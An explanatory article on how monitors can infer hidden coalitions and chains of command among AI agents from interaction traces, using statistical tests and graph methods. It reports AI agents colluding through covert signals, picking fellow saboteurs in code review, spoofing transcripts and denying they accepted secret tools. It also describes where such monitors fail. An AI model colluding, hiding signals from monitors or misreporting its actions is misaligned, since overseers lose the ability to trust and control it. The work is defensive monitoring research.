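# Detecting undisclosed coalitions and chains of command from AI agent interaction traces

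## What interaction traces record and what a monitor must infer from them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, carries it out with software tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and uses the result to pick the next one. Several agents that share a task or an environment form a multi-agent system. Their operators usually set up a declared organisation, giving each agent a role and some permissions and deciding which agents report to which. Agents can also end up in arrangements that nobody set up. A few may form a coalition, working together towards an aim of their own, or a chain of command, in which agents take assignments from an agent that has no authority over them and pass those assignments on. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, counted about 1,200 OpenAI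 agents in July 2026 that should have been isolated from one another but traded over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

A monitor looking for such structure starts from the interaction trace, a long list of the agents' messages, tool calls and other actions, in order and with their times. Here is a short invented trace from a team of four agents that write and release software.

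| Time | Agent | Action | Recipient or object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Planner | sends message | Coder |
| 09:00:04 | Planner | sends message | Tester |
| 09:01:40 | Coder | writes file | parser.py |
| 09:01:55 | Tester | reads file | parser.py |
| 09:02:10 | Tester | sends message | Coder |
| 09:02:31 | Coder | writes file | parser.py |
| 09:02:50 | Deployer | reads file | parser.py |
| 09:02:58 | Deployer | releases build | production server |

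### One log, three graphs

A graph here is a set of agents with arrows between them, and these eight lines support three different ones.

The simplest graph has an arrow for every message. Arrows run from Planner to Coder and Tester, and from Tester to Coder. Deployer has no arrows, so it appears uninvolved.

Now draw an arrow whenever one agent uses another's output. Coder points to Tester and to Deployer, because both read the file that Coder wrote. Deployer is now connected, and Planner has dropped out. (Counting messages as output would bring Planner back, but this log records only that Planner sent them. Nothing in it establishes that anyone read them.)

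The third graph has an arrow wherever one agent's actions change another's, and the log doesn't record these arrows directly. Coder rewrote the file 21 seconds after Tester's message. The message may have prompted the rewrite, or Coder may already have been working on a second draft. Testing this would mean rerunning the episode without the message and checking whether the rewrite still happens. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, builds this difference into its definitions. The software that runs the agents can log that a step used or generated something, but whether the step depended on something must always be inferred, through a replay, a deliberate removal or fault, or a tool that tracks the flow of information. Time order never counts as an arrow in the survey's scheme.

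The graphs can disagree in either direction. If Deployer releases whatever is in the folder at 09:02:58 every morning, it uses Coder's output, but Coder does not influence its decision to release. If Deployer waits until Tester has been quiet for half a minute, Tester influences Deployer although no message or file connects them. Hidden organisation is most likely to involve the second kind of disagreement.

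Researchers met the same ambiguity in human workplaces before AI agents existed. *Discovering Social Networks from Event Logs*, by Van der Aalst, Reijers and Song, comes from process mining, a field that reconstructs how an organisation operates from the logs of its business software. Its sample log has 19 events, five cases and six people. Two of the people, Carol and Mike, have done exactly the same activities but never worked on the same case, so they are close together in a graph of similar work but not directly linked in a graph of shared cases. A third graph shows handovers, where one person's step on a case comes directly after another's. Its arrow from Mike to John means very little, because the two steps could have happened in either order. The method also scales to large organisations, and the same researchers used it to draw such graphs for a Dutch public works department of about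 1,000 civil servants, from more than 33,000 events.

Each event in their logs had a case label and an activity from a known list, which agent logs often lack. Raw agent traces are mostly chronological text. *AgentTrails* (2026), which describes a prototype tool for analysing these traces, identifies the loss of dependency structure as one of the main obstacles. The tool has to rebuild the dependency graph before an analyst can examine it.

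### The inference problem

Given a log and a declared organisation, the monitor must find the groups and reporting lines that the operators did not declare. One way is to draw the graphs, set aside every arrow that the declared roles account for, and ask whether more arrows remain than innocent agents would produce. Suppose the software team's declared roles have Tester reporting to Planner. The message from Tester to Coder is then unexplained. A single message like that is insignificant, but two hundred of them, each followed by Coder doing something new, would start to look like a reporting line.

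Detecting a coalition is hard partly because the monitor doesn't know in advance which agents to suspect. Among *n* agents there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 possible groups of two or more, so eight agents allow 247 groups and twenty allow more than a million. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as a test between two hypotheses, that no group colludes or that at least one group of unknown membership does. They know of no single test that is best for every group size and signal strength, and they suspect that none exists. A statistic that is good at detecting two agents whose behavior is almost perfectly correlated may therefore be poor at detecting six whose behavior is only slightly correlated.

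The log may also cover only some of the agents. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) defines the trace as the outputs, tool calls and timing in each round of only those agents the monitor can see. An agent outside that set could be giving the orders, in which case the log would include only the agents that follow them.

### Why use behaviour when messages exist

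Reading the messages is often easier when a monitor has them in plain language, but quite often it does not have them. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends leaving out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are sensitive and bulky. It also recommends logging a tool's name, but makes the arguments and results opt-in. A companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, lists what a trace can hold without any content: the type of operation, the agent's name and identifier, the conversation it belongs to, the model, and the number of tokens (word fragments) that went in and came out. These are roughly the fields in the sample log above, plus message lengths.

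A monitor can see even less when agents work across company boundaries. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google published in April 2025, lets one firm's agent hand a task to another firm's agent without a person brokering the exchange. Its first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents collaboration without revealing agents' memory, logic or tools as a privacy benefit. It also means that a monitor sees a task go into the other firm's agent and an answer come out, with nothing visible in between. Ghanem treats this as the central constraint, because no organisation can inspect the models, internal activity or private prompts of agents that another organisation runs.

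Full transcripts would not be enough to identify a coalition either, because each one can be harmless on its own. Ghanem describes a procurement platform where agents from competing suppliers submit bids. Some of the agents share a convention about who wins each round, signaled through the phrasing or timing of a bid. Each bid is defensible by itself, and the pattern exists only across bidders and rounds. The agents need to exchange very little information, since naming one winner out of eight takes three bits, or three yes-or-no answers.

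Rose and colleagues found that agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes in one environment, where they had come to collude without instructions to do so. They also built a blackjack task in which agents pass card counts through ordinary-looking public signals. Language models reading the transcripts could not tell colluding games from honest ones unless they first saw a few examples of this kind of signalling. When the examples came from a different collusion task, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. The 2-in-229 figure comes from a single environment and may well not be typical, but it is enough to show that a transcript with no visible sign of collusion is weak evidence that the agents did not collude.

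The record may also be false, which is as much a problem for behavioural methods as for reading. METR found that agents had spoofed parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. They made one command look like another, which corrupts the log's record of actions. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the systems they surveyed, so a trace is about as trustworthy as whoever holds it.

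A log records actions and outcomes but not intent, so a monitor working from behaviour has to infer a coalition's aim from who benefited. This inference can be wrong because agents can benefit by accident. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) point out in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* that agents with the same training data, prompts or rewards can produce similar outputs with no link between them, and that agents may reorganise internally before their behaviour changes. Content would provide only limited evidence of intent, because an agent's written reasoning is a self-report in Wang and colleagues' terms, and a model can cite a document it never used.

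### Eight reviewers and 200 code changes

A small example shows how the basic statistics work. Eight agents, A to H, each independently approve or reject the same 200 proposed changes to a piece of software. Under the declared organisation, they have no leader, no reporting lines and no reason to message one another. The log has 1,600 lines, each with a time, an agent, a change and a verdict.

The message graph among the eight reviewers is empty. The graph of used output is also empty, since they all read code that somebody else wrote. The monitor must therefore rely on the third graph, which it has to infer. A, B and C may have agreed to let certain changes through, D may wait for A's verdict and copy it, or all eight may run on the same model and miss the same bugs. Any of these would make the reviewers' verdicts match more often than expected.

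**Mutual information** measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. For the verdicts *X* and *Y* of two agents it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of approve and reject. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the two agents were unrelated. Say A and B each approve 100 of the 200 changes. They both approve 80, both reject 80, and split on the other 40. Each kind of agreement has probability 0.4 where unrelated agents would have 0.25, and each kind of split has 0.1 where they would have 0.25. The sum is 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4), or about 0.28 bits. Before seeing A's verdict, an observer has one full bit of uncertainty about B's, and seeing it removes a little over a quarter of that.

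Two reviewers who always disagreed would have a full bit of mutual information, as would two who always agreed, because each verdict then determines the other. Mutual information is also symmetric between two agents, so it cannot identify a leader. Transfer entropy is directional. It measures how much one agent's past improves prediction of a second agent's next action, beyond what the second agent's own past predicts. Berg and colleagues stress that mutual information is observational, so a high value may come from direct contact, a third agent, or shared input.

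Even unrelated reviewers will score slightly above zero, about 0.004 bits on average over 200 changes, because chance agreements and disagreements rarely balance exactly. A **permutation test** checks whether a score is larger than chance would produce by comparing it with scores from shuffled data. Suppose A and B both approve only the first three of six changes. There are 20 ways to place B's three approvals, and only one matches A completely, so full agreement would happen by chance one time in 20, a p-value of 0.05. When B's verdicts on all 200 changes are shuffled, more than 95% of shuffles leave A and B agreeing on between 86 and 114 of them. They actually agreed on 160, which is about 8.5 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

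The choice of what to shuffle determines which explanation the test can exclude. Ghanem shuffles the agents' identities, reasoning that innocent agents should be interchangeable with respect to who wins. Shuffling B's verdicts across changes excludes only luck, so two honest reviewers who both reject broken code would fail that test badly.

The **false-positive rate**, which Rose and colleagues call type-I error, is the share of innocent cases that a detector flags. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 logs from innocent agents, its rate is 1%. To get a 1% rate, Ghanem's procedure scores a set of innocent runs and sets the alarm threshold at the level that 99% of them stay below. The rate applies to every comparison a monitor makes. Eight reviewers form 28 pairs, so a test with a 5% rate per pair will flag 1.4 pairs on average even if all the reviewers are innocent.

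**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose three guilty logs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three innocent ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The guilty log scores higher in eight of the nine guilty–innocent pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Despite this high AUROC, a monitor that must not flag any innocent log can flag only logs that score above 0.5, so it misses one of the three guilty logs. For this reason, Ghanem's protocol also calls for the share of guilty cases caught at fixed false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%.

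## When similar actions are evidence of coordination

Two reviewers who both reject a change that crashes the program probably did not coordinate. The crash is a common cause, meaning something that makes agents act alike without either affecting the other. A shared model, prompt or source of information can also be a common cause. Coordination is the dependence between agents' actions that remains after a monitor has accounted for common causes.

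Conditional mutual information puts a number on what remains. For two agents' actions *X* and *Y* and a common cause *Z*, it is

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(z) · I(X;Y | Z = z).

The monitor groups the record by the value of *Z*, computes the mutual information within each group, and averages the results, weighted by group size. The average is zero if the agents act independently within every group, no matter how often their actions match overall.

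### One table, two explanations

In a variant of the earlier example, reviewers A and B both approve 82 of the 200 changes, both reject 82, and split on the other 36, 18 each way. Their mutual information is 0.82 × log₂(1.64) + 0.18 × log₂(0.36), or about 0.32 bits, which is far more than chance would produce.

Now suppose 100 of the changes are good and 100 are bad. Here are two pairs of reviewers who would both produce that record.

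| Pair and changes | Both approve | Only A approves | Only B approves | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pair, good changes | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Independent pair, bad changes | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Linked pair, good changes | 71 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Linked pair, bad changes | 11 | 9 | 9 | 71 |

In the independent pair, each reviewer approves 90% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, regardless of the other's verdict. Both should then approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the good changes, and they do. Once the monitor knows a change's quality, A's verdict doesn't help it predict B's, so the mutual information between the verdicts falls from 0.32 bits to zero.

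The reviewers in the linked pair are less accurate. Each approves 80% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. If they judged independently, they would both reject 4% of the good changes, but they both reject 11%. Because they tend to be wrong about the same changes, about 0.12 bits of mutual information remain after sorting by quality. Sorting rules out only quality as the explanation, so the reviewers may have an agreement or share a blind spot.

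The log rarely records the quality of a change, so a monitor has to estimate it. Suppose it uses an automated test suite that labels 90% of changes correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the reviewers' own. Sorting by those labels leaves the linked pair with 0.19 bits and the independent pair with 0.09. The independent pair's score is no longer zero because the labels are imperfect, so a monitor that treats any score above zero as coordination will flag two honest reviewers.

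Filtering actions by the wrong variable can also create dependence between them. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, decide by tossing fair coins independently, and a log keeps only the changes that at least one of them approved. If A rejected a change in that log, B must have approved it. Their logged decisions therefore have 0.25 bits of mutual information, even though the coin tosses were independent.

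### Two tests from highway contracts

Economists who study bid rigging have the same problem, because honest bids on a difficult road job are all high. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) derives conditions that competitive bids must meet after allowing for costs, and turns two of them into tests.

The reviewer example above used the conditional independence test. In bidding, after controlling for public information about the firms' costs, one competitive firm's bid should not help predict another's. Exchangeability means that a competitive firm should respond to its rivals' costs in the same way whichever rivals have those costs, so swapping two firms' circumstances should swap their bids. A firm that bids less aggressively against a particular rival violates exchangeability.

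The data came from seal coating, a cheap treatment that extends the life of a road. Firms in Minnesota and the Dakotas submitted sealed bids for 495 public contracts between 1994 and 1998, and the lowest bidder won. For 138 of these contracts, Bajari and Ye had a usable engineer's estimate of the cost. They divided each bid by that estimate and used a regression to predict the ratio from the firm's distance to the site, how much of its capacity was already in use, its experience in the state, and the distance and spare capacity of its rivals. The regression also included a separate adjustment for each auction and each of the 11 largest firms. An agreement between firms might appear in the residual, the part of the ratio that the regression could not predict.

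To test for conditional independence, Bajari and Ye correlated the residuals of every pair of large firms that had met in at least four auctions. They converted each correlation *r* over *n* auctions into a test score, ½ ln[(1+r)/(1−r)] × √(n−3), which is roughly a standard normal variable if the firms are independent. Four of the 23 pairs failed the test at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one failure. Three of the four had met in 15 auctions or fewer, and people in the industry told Bajari and Ye that these firms worked in different submarkets. The remaining pair, firms 2 and 4, had met 67 times and had a correlation of −0.52 and a score of −4.7.

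The minus sign means that firm 4 tended to bid high when firm 2 bid low, as it would if the two took turns winning and the loser put in a token bid. A monitor that looks only for matching actions would miss agents that coordinate by dividing up the work.

However, the regression itself may produce part of this negative correlation. It fits a separate adjustment to every auction, so the residuals within each auction must add up to zero. With three equally noisy honest bidders, that alone gives a correlation of −0.5 between any two of them, and these auctions averaged about 3.3 bidders. Bajari and Ye compared their correlations with zero, so the evidence against firms 2 and 4 is probably weaker than a score of −4.7 suggests.

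Only one pair of firms, 2 and 5, failed the exchangeability test (p = 0.004). Both firms' owners had been penalized before for rigging bids in this market, and firm 2's owner had gone to prison for it. Bajari and Ye still did not conclude that the firms were colluding. They asked two industry veterans what profit margins were plausible, then estimated the margins that competition and collusion would each imply. Collusion implied margins far above what the veterans considered plausible, and the estimated probability of competition was close to 1.

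Bajari and Ye's most useful lesson for monitors is in a footnote. An early version of their regression left out each firm's experience in the state, and many pairs of firms failed both tests. Contractors who were told of the pattern immediately pointed out that knowing a state's regulations matters. Adding experience, the missing common cause, removed many of the false suspicions. The contractors had no such explanation for firms 2 and 4 or firms 2 and 5.

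A careful cartel can pass both tests. If every firm calculates its honest bid and multiplies it by 1.1, the bids remain exchangeable and independent given costs, and the public pays 10% too much. Bajari and Ye also proved that if costs never vary in the data, an analyst usually cannot distinguish competition from a cartel that includes only some of the firms. The eight code reviewers pose a similar problem because all eight see every change, so the panel never varies. If the operator rotated the panel, a monitor could check whether A approves comparable changes more often when B is also reviewing.

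### What to shuffle

Permutation tests make the same assumptions as these regressions, though these are implicit in how the verdicts are shuffled. The table below shows how many standard deviations each pair's 164 agreements are above the shuffled average, for three ways of shuffling B's verdicts.

| How B's verdicts are shuffled | Independent pair | Linked pair |
|---|---|---|
| Across all 200 changes | 9.0 | 9.0 |
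| Among changes with the same test-suite label | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Among changes of the same true quality | 0.0 | 6.2 |

The first shuffle rules out only luck and gives both pairs the same score, so a tiny p-value from it is no stronger evidence of coordination than a modest one. Only the last shuffle breaks just B's link to A and keeps B's competence intact. In the highway data, the right shuffle would swap residuals among the bidders within each auction, so that the shuffled data keep the same zero-sum arithmetic.

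A plain mutual information score is much easier to interpret when innocent agents have no reason to match. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) showed that mutual information between players' actions is a good indicator of collusion, including partial collusion, in repeated rock-paper-scissors. A sensible player in that game chooses at random. If two colluders follow a secret schedule in half the rounds and choose at random in the rest, they will match two times in three, giving a score of 0.33 bits. That is almost exactly the score of the honest reviewers, but in rock-paper-scissors it is very hard to explain innocently. The paper also applied the method to poker, where some dependence is innocent because honest players respond to the same bets and, in many versions, to the same face-up cards.

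### Ten agents guessing a number

Language-model agents can become dependent on each other without exchanging messages. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

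Agents do worse in this game when they all act alike. If all ten respond to "too low" by raising their guesses by the same amount, the total overshoots, and then they all lower their guesses again. A group usually needs some agents to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents got the rules and the advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also got a character with a name, job and personality. The last condition kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

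To look for coordination, Riedl split up the information that two agents' current guesses carry about the same two agents' next guesses:

information from both = unique to *i* + unique to *j* + redundant + synergistic.

The redundant part is the information that either agent's guess would reveal alone. The synergistic part is the information available only from both guesses together. For example, if a lamp lights up whenever two coins land the same way, neither coin alone gives any information about the lamp, but together they determine it. Synergy between agents suggests that the pair is doing something neither agent's own behaviour would predict.

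About 32% of all groups and 37% of the plain groups showed significant synergy at the 5% level, even though the agents had no instruction to coordinate. All ten agents receive the same feedback and follow the same advice, so whether this synergy is evidence of coordination depends on how well the analysis removes these two strong common causes. In one set of checks, Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and tried two different baselines. These are the resulting p-values for synergy above the baseline.

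| What the baseline removes | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A straight-line trend over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.99 |
| The behaviour of agents that each do a binary search alone | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

The two baselines lead to opposite conclusions about the same games. With only a trend removed, the plain and persona groups seem to coordinate and the others don't. Only the agents that were thinking about each other seem to coordinate once independent feedback-following is removed. Riedl trusts the second baseline more and attributes the 0.99 to sparse data. That is reasonable because independent binary search is the innocent explanation to rule out, but a p-value of 0.025 from one of many checks would be weak evidence on its own.

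A different measure gives better evidence of coordination. It captures how well the current guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error. With a time trend removed, it was clearly above zero only when agents thought about each other (p below 10⁻¹³) and indistinguishable from zero in the other two conditions. The three conditions had similar success rates, so the coordination did not obviously help, but a group can coordinate without gaining from it.

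Riedl also used shuffles to identify the kind of coordination present. Swapping guesses among the agents within a round keeps the group's total but breaks any lasting roles, such as one agent always guessing high, so a pattern that disappears after this shuffle depends on who the agents are. Reordering short blocks of rounds keeps the roles within each block but breaks longer sequences of mutual adjustment, so a pattern that disappears after this shuffle depends on how the agents adapt.

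The feedback in this game is hard to fit into the definition of coordination because it is both a common cause and a channel. All ten agents receive it, and each agent's guess changes the total, which changes the feedback and then what the others do next. A monitor that conditions on the feedback will remove both effects. The same problem arises when agents share a code repository or a task board. Separating the two roles requires measures that track effects over time.

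### Accounts that post alike

Investigators of coordinated social-media accounts handle the common-cause problem mostly by weighting shared items. They list what each account has shared (links, hashtags, images, reposts), connect accounts whose lists overlap, discard the weak connections and examine the remaining clusters. Popular items would connect nearly every account, so rarer items usually count for more. A common weight is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a news story shared by 5,000 has a weight of log₂(2), or 1, while a link shared by four has a weight of log₂(2,500), or about 11.3.

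Timing can help rule out more explanations. If two accounts post the same obscure link within seconds of each other twenty times, similar interests can't easily explain it, but a common cause still might. Members of a fan club may all act on the same newsletter, and two unrelated businesses may use the same scheduling software.

The approach also applies to agent traces. It is almost no evidence of coordination if two agents both open the project's main file, but much more suspicious if they both invent the same odd file name. Among people, a rare shared choice is good evidence of contact or at least of a common source, but it is much weaker evidence among language models, which often make the same unusual choice because they are similar to one another.

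### How alike language models' mistakes are

The best way to measure this resemblance is to compare mistakes. Two good models will give the same right answers because the answers are right, but there are usually several ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

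Models shared more mistakes when they had the same developer, the same underlying architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem may get worse as models improve. One pair in the smaller set, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. A monitor that saw this pair's answers in a log would have strong statistical grounds to suspect coordination, but an undisclosed shared origin is far more likely.

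Later measurements are similar or more extreme. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Groups of agents are affected more than pairs, because small correlations add up. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges. The number of independent judges that *k* correlated ones are worth is

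k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation),

which for nine judges gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Fifty-one unanimous mistakes would look like a conspiracy to anyone who assumed the judges were independent.

Some of the overlap comes from habits that have nothing to do with the question. Suppose two models favour the same wrong option when unsure, picking it in 60% of their errors and each of the other two wrong options in 20%. They will then coincide on 44% of their joint errors, instead of the 33% expected if they chose evenly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, allowed for this with a comparison that preserves each model's pattern of answers. In an exploratory check, the two smaller of three Claude models still shared more wrong answers with GPT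 models than their habits could explain. The remaining overlap comes from something about the individual questions that misleads both companies' models, so a monitor can't remove it by correcting for habits.

Using models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the chance that two models both accept a false claim into a part due to their error rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, and a part due to the correlation *ρ* between their errors:

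P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, partly by using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%). With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for different families (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

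In the code-review example, A and B are each wrong on 10% of changes, so if their errors were independent they would both approve 1 in every 100 bad changes. With a correlation of 0.36 they would both approve 4.2, and with 0.26 they would both approve 3.3. At the higher correlation, two honest reviewers still have about 0.06 bits of mutual information after a monitor sorts the changes by their true quality, half as much as the linked pair had. A coalition that let through a few extra bad changes would be very hard to distinguish from two honest copies of one model.

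Without correct answers, a monitor can't measure these correlations directly, but it can catch some shared errors by presenting each claim alongside its opposite. If two models each accept both "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the reverse, they share an error, because one of those claims must be false. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims two models jointly accepted were false, and that this check could certify at least 11% as false without an answer key. The check misses cases where both models confidently hold the same wrong view, and it can't distinguish a shared flaw from an agreement between the models.

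Agents can act alike because they share a model, prompt or task, so a detector that assumes innocent agents act independently cannot distinguish this similarity from coordination. It has to compare the suspected agents with innocent agents that have the same models, prompts and tasks.

### Copies that reach the same plan

Suppose an operator starts ten copies of one model in separate sandboxes, gives them the same task and no way to communicate, and all ten decide to skip a slow safety check. They are not coordinating by the definition used here, because the shared model, prompt and task explain the match. If every copy always skips the check, the mutual information between their choices is also zero, because each choice is certain in advance and an observer learns nothing new about one copy by watching another.

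In practice the copies will vary a little, and an operator can test whether shared causes that stay fixed between runs explain their similarity. The test pairs one copy's choices from, say, Monday's run with another copy's choices from Tuesday's run of the same tasks. These two copies share all the fixed causes but could not affect each other. If cross-run and same-run pairs both match 70% of the time, there is no extra similarity for coordination to explain. If same-run pairs match 85% of the time instead, something specific to the run connects them. It may still be innocent, such as a shared random seed, a cached reply or a web page that changed overnight.

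The ten copies may have been in contact even if the message log is empty, because any action that the others can see can serve as a message. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in the moves of language-model agents playing four standard games with explicit, restricted or no communication.

In a harder version of the case, a copy might reason that the others are copies too, that they will probably think as it does, and that it should therefore choose the plan they are all most likely to choose. People do this when they agree to meet in a city without naming a place and both go to the main station. This seems to be coordination, since each copy acts on what it expects the others to do. But the cross-run test would not detect it, because copies that reason this way in one run will also match copies that reason this way in another.

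Exchangeability is more useful here than conditional independence. The operator can keep the task fixed and vary only whether a copy is told that the other agents are copies of itself, that they are a different model, or that it is working alone. If the copy skips the safety check equally often in every version, the behavior doesn't depend on the other agents, and the remedy is to retrain or replace the model. If it skips the check mainly when it expects copies of itself to do the same, its plan depends on that expectation, and isolating the agents from one another will not stop it.

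## When a coordinated group is a coalition

Agents can coordinate without being a coalition, as the members of any well-run team do. After accounting for common causes, a monitor still has to determine which agents belong to the group, and whether the group serves itself at the expense of the system's objective or other agents. It can identify the members by looking at which agents act together, but to judge whom the group serves, it needs different data on how each agent's actions helped or harmed everyone else. A monitor may correctly find that reviewers A and B work as a pair and still be wrong to suspect them, because the operator may have asked them to.

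### Finding the members

A dependence graph gives every pair of agents a weight for how strongly their actions depend on each other. Conditional mutual information works as a weight because it is never negative and is the same in both directions. Measurements of agents' internal activity could also supply the weights. Spectral partitioning then divides the agents into groups with strong internal links and weak links to other groups. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) traces the two-group version to work by the mathematician Fiedler in 1973.

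Suppose A and B have a link of weight 1, C and D have another, and the four links between the pairs have weight 0.1 each. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) derives the following procedure in several ways.

1. Add up each agent's weights. Every agent here has 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.
2. Build a matrix with these totals on the diagonal and minus each pair's weight everywhere else. This matrix is the graph's Laplacian, *L*.

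| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | −1 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.2 | −1 |
| D | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | 1.2 |

3. Find the eigenvectors of *L*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per agent, that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. Its eigenvalue is the stretching factor.
4. Discard (1, 1, 1, 1). It always has eigenvalue 0, because every row adds up to zero, and it treats all agents alike.
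5. Take the eigenvector with the next-smallest eigenvalue, and group the agents by the sign of their numbers.

In this example that eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying the top row by it gives 1.2 − 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the other rows give 0.4 or −0.4, with the same signs as the eigenvector's entries, so the eigenvalue is 0.4. The signs group A with B and C with D.

To see why this works, give each agent *i* a score *fᵢ*. The Laplacian has the property that

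fᵀLf = Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. The result is small when strongly linked agents have similar scores. Splitting the true pairs with scores of 1 and −1 costs 4 × 0.1 × 2² = 1.6, while splitting A and C from B and D costs 8.8. The second eigenvector has the lowest cost of any list of the same length whose scores add up to zero. That last condition keeps the groups reasonably balanced. Without it, as von Luxburg notes, the cheapest cut often just removes a single agent.

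Finding the best balanced split exactly is infeasible for large graphs, so the spectral method lets each agent's score be any number, then divides the agents by the sign of their scores. The resulting split can be much worse than the best one. On one ladder-shaped graph of 40 agents with some rungs missing, the best split cuts two links, but the spectral method cuts ten.

Grouping agents by sign also causes trouble when there are more than two groups. Suppose a fifth agent, E, has a link of 0.05 to each of the others. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.25, 0.45, 2.25 and 2.25, and the second eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1, −4). A monitor that groups by sign would put A, B, C and D together and leave E out. The split between the two pairs appears only in the third eigenvector, (1, 1, −1, −1, 0). The usual remedy is to choose a number of groups *k*, use each agent's entries in the first *k* eigenvectors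 as its coordinates, and group the points with a standard clustering algorithm. To choose *k*, analysts look for a jump in the eigenvalues. Here the jump comes after the third eigenvalue, which correctly suggests three groups.

Overlapping groups are harder to detect. Suppose the fifth agent instead works closely with all four others, with links of weight 1. The second eigenvector gives it a score of zero, so the sign rule assigns it arbitrarily to one pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 1.4, 3.2, 3.2 and 5, with no obvious jump. A partition puts each agent in only one group, so it cannot represent an agent that belongs to two coalitions or carries messages between them.

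The method will also split any graph, even one that contains only noise, so a monitor should check that shuffled logs don't produce an equally clean split. If the weights still partly reflect which agents run on the same model, the groups may just be model families. Von Luxburg warns that results can be quite sensitive to how the analyst builds the graph, for example to the threshold below which a link counts as zero.

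An agent's choice of partners is another clue to coalition membership. In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, models that submitted sabotaged code could request a reviewer. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families picked fellow saboteurs 29.2% to 38.5% of the time, when random choice would give 20%. A monitor would need many requests to detect this preference. In ten requests, an agent would pick a fellow saboteur three or four times instead of two, a difference the monitor could easily attribute to luck.

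Being invited to join a coalition also doesn't make an agent a member. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models a secret advantage in a game, which they could use only if a partner they chose also agreed. When the advantage was a strategic hint, GPT-4.1 always accepted and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, but Claude refused every invitation. A monitor that drew a link for each invitation would have put Claude at the centre of a coalition it had declined to join.

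Asking the agents doesn't settle the matter. In a follow-up with four newer models, Zeng and Rudzicz asked agents that had already accepted a tool to report whether they had accepted it. When the observer could see only this report and not the record, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the secret tools, Claude Opus 5 never denied it, and two OpenAI models sometimes did.

### Who helped whom

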